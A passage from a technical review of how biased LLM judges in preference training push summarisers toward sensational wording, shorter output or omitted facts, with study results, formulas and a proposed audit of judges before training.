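The 188.6% rise in disinformation in the study's abstract is for Qwen trained with comments, which went from about 17 disinformation posts to 49 on the 1,024 test articles. Llama's count fell from about 80 to 57 under the same training, although the simulated readers preferred both trained models' posts to the original models' posts.

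Disinformation differs from sensational wording because it adds a false claim. A parallel experiment with campaign statements came closer to measuring tone, using GPT-4o to detect populist rhetoric, including inflammatory attacks on opponents. The share of statements containing such rhetoric rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24.5% and 25.0% for Llama. The increases were small, but they occurred in all four trained models.

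GPT-4o Mini saw only the competing messages and chose what appealed to a particular reader or voter. A judge that also has the source can check an alarming claim against it. Pursuing engagement can also make a text more polarised without any training. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), the median polarisation score of news texts rose from 6 to 7 when an LLM rewrote them to be more engaging.

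### Captivating texts preferred to summaries

*Introducing Spotlight* (2025) trained models to prefer captivating texts to complete ones. A "spotlight" is a short account of a document's most interesting parts, meant to make people want to read the rest. The researchers used existing texts as examples, including news headlines with their descriptions, the key points that scientists list for their papers, and transcripts of short research talks.

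Llama 3 8B was first trained to imitate spotlights, then trained with DPO. In every preference pair, the spotlight was the preferred text and a GPT-4 summary of the same document was the rejected one. No judge compared the two texts, but the labels are the same as a judge would produce if it always ranked captivating content above completeness.

The table shows the score for key facts in samples of 60 existing spotlights and human-written summaries per dataset, then an automatic factuality score for the trained model's output.

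| Dataset | Key facts in existing spotlights | Key facts in summaries | Factuality before DPO | Factuality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.061 | 0.143 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Research papers | 0.042 | 0.112 | 70.1 | 73.0 |
| Wikipedia | 0.030 | 0.239 | 78.7 | 77.5 |
| Research talks | 0.069 | 0.315 | 78.1 | 80.2 |

The scores for key facts are low partly because the researchers counted only exact matches. Still, spotlights contained less than half as many key facts as summaries in every dataset. Length explains little of this gap, because news spotlights averaged 48 words and news summaries 60, and spotlights of research talks were slightly longer than the summaries.

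After DPO, the factuality score of the model's output rose on three datasets and fell on Wikipedia. The existing spotlights were about as faithful as the summaries, scoring higher on two datasets and lower on the other two. A developer who checks only faithfulness would therefore not notice the missing facts.

The study did not count key facts in the model's output, so it doesn't show how much less complete DPO made the summaries. After DPO, the output shared fewer words with GPT-4's summaries on all four datasets and drew less evenly from the different parts of each document, which are indirect signs of a loss. Some of the change could be stylistic, because the model may have learned to avoid GPT-4's way of writing as well as its choice of facts.

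The researchers did not measure emotional tone either, but in one failure they report, the model turned a paper on measuring workload into an advertisement for a "breakthrough technology", which resembles sensational wording. They describe this as putting engagement ahead of the facts.

### The reward determines the direction

Training on preferences can make a model's writing calmer or more dramatic, depending on what the reward favours. The headline experiment is the best evidence for this, because changing the reward affected sensationalism much more than adding reinforcement learning did. The experiment by Krasitskii and colleagues produced a calmer tone, which shows that preference training doesn't always make writing more dramatic, though the cause remains uncertain.

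An LLM judge's effect would therefore depend on its own preference on emotional tone, and the evidence on that is mixed. Recent models rated events as more severe when headlines used emotional wording, while judges from 2024 tended to reject answers rewritten in an emotional tone. Training could magnify even a slight preference in either direction.

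## Corrections to the judge and to the preference pairs

Developers who suspect a judge of bias can change how it reaches its verdicts or change the preference pairs they train on. Showing the judge the article weakened the effect of emotional headlines. Summarisers kept more key content when they learned from SCURank's rankings or fact-by-fact scores than from direct rankings or overall scores. The modified KL penalty for emotional words changes neither the judge nor the pairs, so it can't correct a wrong label. Each of the other methods addresses only one part of the claim.

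### Recording the evidence before choosing

Tapwal and colleagues designed Proof-Before-Preference (May 2026) for judges whose verdicts depend on something other than the content of the summaries. The judge works in three steps:

1. It writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with a passage from the source or the summaries.
2. It scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only these notes, which it can no longer change.
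3. It adds up the scores, with equal weights unless the developer sets others, and ranks the summaries.

The researchers compared this method with a plain judge, which gives a verdict and a short explanation, and a criteria judge, which considers the same four criteria without finalizing its notes first. They tested all three on five open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a good judge should usually call a tie. Two people each checked 100 pairs and found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them.

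Tapwal and colleagues tested whether irrelevant cues changed the verdicts by keeping the texts the same and varying the labels beside them. The standard labels credited one summary to an LLM and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the source. Other conditions had no labels, swapped labels, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The table shows how many of 1,000 pairs the five judges called ties, from the lowest count to the highest.

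| Labels shown | Plain judge | Criteria judge | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Standard | 0 | 76–215 | 825–925 |
| Swapped | 0 | 71–210 | 823–923 |
| Uninformative badge | 0 | 95–240 | 816–928 |

Without labels, the plain judge split its choices almost evenly. With the standard labels, it chose the summary credited to an LLM in 750 to 1,000 cases. The labels hardly affected Proof-Before-Preference's choices. In a fifth condition, the judge decided with swapped labels and then saw the correct ones. The plain and criteria judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% for Proof-Before-Preference.

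The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret. The plain judge still chose the first summary in at least 750 cases, which Tapwal and colleagues describe as resistance to misleading labels in one place and as strong susceptibility in another. They also report that up to 77% of the remaining shift in verdicts under Proof-Before-Preference went toward the summary that the standard labels favoured. For the model with the 77% figure, this amounted to only about 10 verdicts in 1,000.

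In two further tests, which come closer to the claim about wording, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing its facts. Either change moved 4% to 11% of the plain judge's verdicts toward the altered summary, 8% to 14% of the criteria judge's, and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. Listing criteria therefore made the judge easier to sway, possibly because confident prose earned extra points for fluency. A confident tone differs from sensational wording, so the effect of Proof-Before-Preference on summary Z of the factory fire, which describes a "nightmare" blaze, is unknown.

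A judge that called every pair a tie would pass all these tests, so there should also be a test in which one summary is better. Tapwal and colleagues did compare LLM summaries with extracts from the older programs, and the judges chose the LLM's summary in at least 970 of 1,000 cases. But they don't say which of the three methods produced those verdicts, and they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

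The experiment provides even less evidence about omissions, because the prompt specified 500-word summaries of documents of 500 to 1,200 tokens, which left little to omit. Writing a note on completeness might lead the judge to quote the inspectors' warning and detect that X lacks it. But if the judge misses the warning in the first step, it can't add it later. Equal weights could also hide an omission that the judge did detect, because a higher score for conciseness can cancel out a lower score for completeness.

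A high tie rate leaves fewer preference pairs for training. Without labels, the method reached a decision on only about 60 to 180 of the 1,000 pairs. A high tie rate is reasonable for paraphrases, but a developer would need to check that the judge doesn't also call a tie between X and Y.

### Metrics for agreement and completeness

Instead of changing the prompt, developers can discount verdicts that depend on the order of the summaries. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi2*, proposed a Preference Alignment Score for summaries of several documents. An LLM judge compares a summary with a baseline in both orders, and the score is

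$$\text{PAS} = W \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(C-0.5)}},$$

where $W$ is the summary's win rate, either the higher of the two orders or their average, and $C$ is the share of verdicts that agree across the two orders. If a judge always picks the first text, the higher win rate is 1 and $C$ is 0, so the score is only about 0.007. If the judge prefers X to Y in both orders every time, X scores 0.993 although Y is more complete. The metric addresses position bias and leaves a consistent preference for the wrong content untouched.

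Their second metric measures omissions. GPT-4o splits a reference summary into content units and counts how many the new summary states. Cao and colleagues used this metric to evaluate several ways of producing one summary from two to six candidates. The table shows the percentage of the reference's content units that the final summary states. GPT-4o mini combined the candidates where a method required it.

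| Method | MultiNews | OpenASP |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | 47.13 | 42.35 |
| LLM picks the best candidate | 47.44–48.34 | 43.86–45.00 |
| LLM combines candidates without the sources | 49.14–51.70 | 44.36–46.35 |
| LLM combines candidates and rereads the sources | 52.35–54.64 | 46.07–47.82 |

Picking the best candidate is a form of direct ranking, although the judge had to explain its reasoning first. Picking one didn't make the summaries less complete, but it added at most 1.2 points on the news articles in MultiNews and 2.7 on OpenASP. The judge may have given completeness little weight, or the candidates may have been about equally complete. Combining the candidates worked better, possibly because each kept facts that others had dropped.

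The content-unit metric doesn't penalise length and, like the automated test in FeedSum, misses any key fact that the reference summary leaves out. Cao and colleagues didn't compare either metric with new human judgements.

### Keeping only consistent verdicts

Developers can also test both orders when they build preference pairs. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, did this for short Chinese essays, not summaries, to try to make a small model's writing less formulaic. The model, based on Qwen3 0.6B, wrote eight candidates for each of 32 prompts. Qian then formed 382 pairs of essays that differed in length by at most 100 characters.

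GLM-5.3-Flash, a 2026 model, judged each pair in two separate runs, with the texts in opposite orders. In an earlier qualifying test, it got all 16 pairs with known answers right. Qian kept the 307 pairs on which both runs chose the same text, and used 240 for training and 67 for testing.

The first model, trained with DPO on 89 pairs, won 18 comparisons with the untrained model, lost 2 and tied 4. Its repetition rate fell from 0.114 to zero. But when Qian trained on all 240 pairs for more steps, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompt asked for about 300. In 68% of the consistent pairs, the judge had chosen the shorter text, and DPO amplified that preference. Even with the permitted difference in length narrowed to 30 characters, the median was only 121.

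Checking both orders can even strengthen a bias that both verdicts share. Suppose a judge would choose X over W 55% of the time if position had no effect, and being first multiplies a summary's odds by $k$. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds of X among the pairs that survive are

$$\frac{0.55\,k}{0.45} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45\,k} = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^2 \approx 1.49.$$

The position bias cancels out, but the preference for X rises from 55% to about 60%. At the theoretical optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, this increase would produce X in about 98% of cases instead of 88%. The increase may be smaller in practice because real verdicts on the same pair aren't fully independent. Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids it.

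Qian repaired some of the damage by adding a term to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\eta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term rewards the model for giving the preferred text $y_w$ a high probability, averaged over its length $|y_w|$. This keeps the model close to the texts the judge chose, so it doesn't just learn that shorter is better. With $\eta = 0.3$, the median rose to 173 characters, but the improvements in style disappeared. With $\eta = 0.1$, the style improved and the model won 77% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but its median of 156 characters was still a third below the untrained model's. Qian also gives a median of 213 for this version, so it is uncertain how much of the lost length the term restored.

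Stating more facts usually takes more words, so a strict limit on length difference also removes many of the pairs that could teach a summariser to be complete. It would be better to keep some pairs in which the longer summary uses its extra words to state a key fact, and to check that the judge prefers it for that reason.

### Building pairs from measured coverage

FairPO, a training method from 2025, replaces the judge's verdict with a measurement. It targets the neglect of minority views in summaries of many documents, so it addresses bias toward content that is frequent across sources. Li and colleagues had a model summarise collections of reviews or tweets labelled by sentiment, ideology or stance. They then identified the group each summary over-represented most and the group it under-represented most.

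Next, they removed 10% of the documents, chosen at random from the over-represented group, and generated a second summary. They did the same for the under-represented group to get a third. Of the three, they labelled the one with the best Equal Coverage score as preferred and the one with the worst as rejected. Changing the input produces candidates that differ in whose views they include, whereas repeated summaries of the same documents may all neglect the same group.

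FairPO also gives each summary a weight during training, based on which groups recent summaries have neglected. For a preferred summary and a single group, the weight is

$$w = \frac{2}{1 + (O/U)^{C/\tau}}.$$

Here $O$ and $U$ measure how strongly recent summaries have over-represented and under-represented the group. $C$ is positive if this summary over-represents the group and negative if it under-represents it, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight responds. Suppose $U$ is twice $O$. A summary that over-represents the group with $C/\tau = 1$ then gets a weight of 1.33, and one that under-represents it with $C/\tau = -1$ gets 0.67. Li and colleagues average these weights over the groups and reverse the formula for rejected summaries.

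They tested the method on three models from 2024. The table shows average scores for three datasets, multiplied by 100, and lower scores are fairer. Equal Coverage measures fairness within each summary, and Coverage Parity measures whether the summaries as a whole keep favouring the same groups.

| Model | Equal Coverage: untrained | DPO | FairPO | Coverage Parity: untrained | DPO | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
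| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.39 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.46 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The DPO models also learned from pairs chosen by Equal Coverage, but those pairs came from repeated summaries of the full collection. These models got about two thirds of FairPO's improvement in Equal Coverage, so choosing pairs by a measure of coverage accounts for most of the gain. FairPO's advantage was larger on Coverage Parity, which its weights target directly.

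People compared 30 pairs of review summaries and found the FairPO model's fairer in 18 and the DPO model's fairer in 9. Li and colleagues report this difference as significant, but under a sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the methods were equally fair. An evaluation with Prometheus 2, an LLM judge, showed no loss of fluency, relevance or factual accuracy compared with the untrained models.

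FairPO needs a label for every document, and it ignores groups that make up 10% of the documents or less, so it does not protect a view held by one person in twenty. It also balances groups rather than facts. If the newspapers that reported the inspectors' warning also reported the deaths, a summary could represent those newspapers fairly well without mentioning the warning.

### Counting opinions before writing

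*REFER* changes the summariser's prompt and uses no training or judge. The prompt instructs the model to count how many documents express each opinion, then write a summary that reflects those counts. In one example with eight reviews, Llama 3.1 70B's output began with a count of four positive and four negative. The 8-billion-parameter version did not follow the instruction to count.

The researchers tested five models on sets of eight product reviews and sets of 30 political tweets. One measure compares the mix of opinions in a summary with the mix in its sources, and a score of zero means they match. The table shows the review results for two of the models, which were prompted to think step by step, with and without the instruction to count.

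| Reviews | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, counting | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half positive, half negative | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Three quarters positive | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Three quarters negative | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Counting helped GPT-4o slightly with every mix of reviews but helped Llama only when most reviews were positive. On tweets, it improved Llama 3.1 70B's score for all three mixes, for example from 0.39 to 0.35 (lower is better) when the two parties were equally represented. With a simpler prompt, counting made Llama 3.1 8B worse on balanced reviews, from 0.29 to 0.35. Giving the models the true counts worked best, which suggests that some of the remaining error comes from miscounting.

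The mix of reviews mattered far more than the prompt. Summaries matched their sources best when most reviews were positive and worst when most were negative. This suggests the models favor positive opinions whether or not they are common, which a general preference for frequent content wouldn't explain.

*REFER* is designed to represent views proportionally, so it can restore a minority view that a model would otherwise drop, but it still gives common views more space. The prompt must also name the opinions to count, so a developer who doesn't know about the inspectors' warning can't ask the model how many newspapers mention it. Developers could give a judge a similar instruction, but the researchers tested only summarisers.

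### Rewarding coverage of topics

A reward that measures which topics a summary covers can replace a judge's preference altogether. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, had Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, list the topics of each source document and of the summary. They then measured how similar each source topic was to each summary topic. Coverage is the average of the best matches for the source topics:

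$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of topics in the source document, and $M_{ij}$ is the similarity between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$. Precision is calculated the same way with the source and summary swapped, so it falls when the summary introduces unrelated topics. The reward combines coverage and precision for each document, averages the results over documents, and adds a smaller reward for staying close to a target length.

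The researchers trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several summaries of the same sources and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward model that OpenAssistant had built to predict human preferences. The results for Multi-News, a collection of news articles, were:

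| Model | Topic coverage | Topic precision | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, untrained | 0.513 | 0.622 | 27.22 |
| 0.5B, human-preference reward | 0.492 | 0.583 | 33.07 |
| 0.5B, topic reward | 0.540 | 0.676 | 39.62 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.538 | 0.672 | 37.09 |

With the topic reward, the small model matched one fourteen times its size, while the human-preference reward lowered topic coverage on news. On Multi-XScience, a collection of research abstracts, both rewards raised coverage from 0.490, the topic reward to 0.554 and the human-preference reward to 0.506. The drop on news fits the worry that rewarding general preference can make summaries less complete, but the reward model was small and was not an LLM judge.

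The topic scores favour the topic-trained model because they were part of its reward. ROUGE-1 is more independent, though some of the gain over the untrained model may come from better control of length. GPT-4.1 also compared 100 pairs of news summaries in both orders, and preferred the topic-trained model to the untrained one 79 times in one order and 69 in the other. On the research abstracts, the figures were only 57 and 54.

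Topics are also less precise than facts. A summary containing "the factory had undergone inspections" could earn credit for the topic of inspections without reporting the warning. Averaging over documents also favours frequent content. If eight newspapers mention the leak and two mention the warning, covering the leak improves the score for four times as many documents as covering the warning.

### An audit before training

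A developer could test a judge for each part of the claim before using its verdicts. The following audit illustrates how, but it is not a published procedure. Its pairs are modelled on the summaries of the factory fire, and each pair uses a different article.

| Pair | Difference | Result that would suggest a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Y and X | Y states one more key fact | Y wins only about half the time |
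| X and W | X states a common fact, W an equally important rare one | X wins more than half the time |
| Z and X | Z adds sensational wording | Z wins more than half the time |

The developer should match lengths where possible. To match Y, X could include an unimportant detail from the article that takes as many words as the warning. The plain version of Z could use a longer neutral phrase that adds no facts. For X and W, people should first confirm that the two facts are equally important. The developer could then repeat the rare fact in half of the articles to test whether its frequency in the source affects the verdict.

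The judge should receive the same prompt that will produce the training labels, including the article, and compare each pair of summaries in both orders. A summary scores 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both times. Its win rate is its average score over all pairs.

Detecting a small bias takes many pairs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% at the 5% significance level, treating each pair as one independent verdict, the developer needs

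$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

pairs of each type. A true rate of 60% would take about 190. Rewrites of the same article don't count as independent pairs. If the developer discards inconsistent verdicts and keeps 80% of pairs, as Qian did, the audit has to start with about 970.

Running three tests at the 5% level gives up to a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by three would prevent this, but would raise the number of pairs needed to about 1,040 of each type. Comparing Z with Y in a further set of pairs would test the claim most directly.

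Artificial pairs may not reveal every bias that affects real candidates. The developer should also count how often, in a sample of the pairs selected for training, the preferred summary is shorter, more dramatic or less complete than the rejected one. This count would have revealed the preference for shorter texts in Qian's data before the model's essays became shorter.
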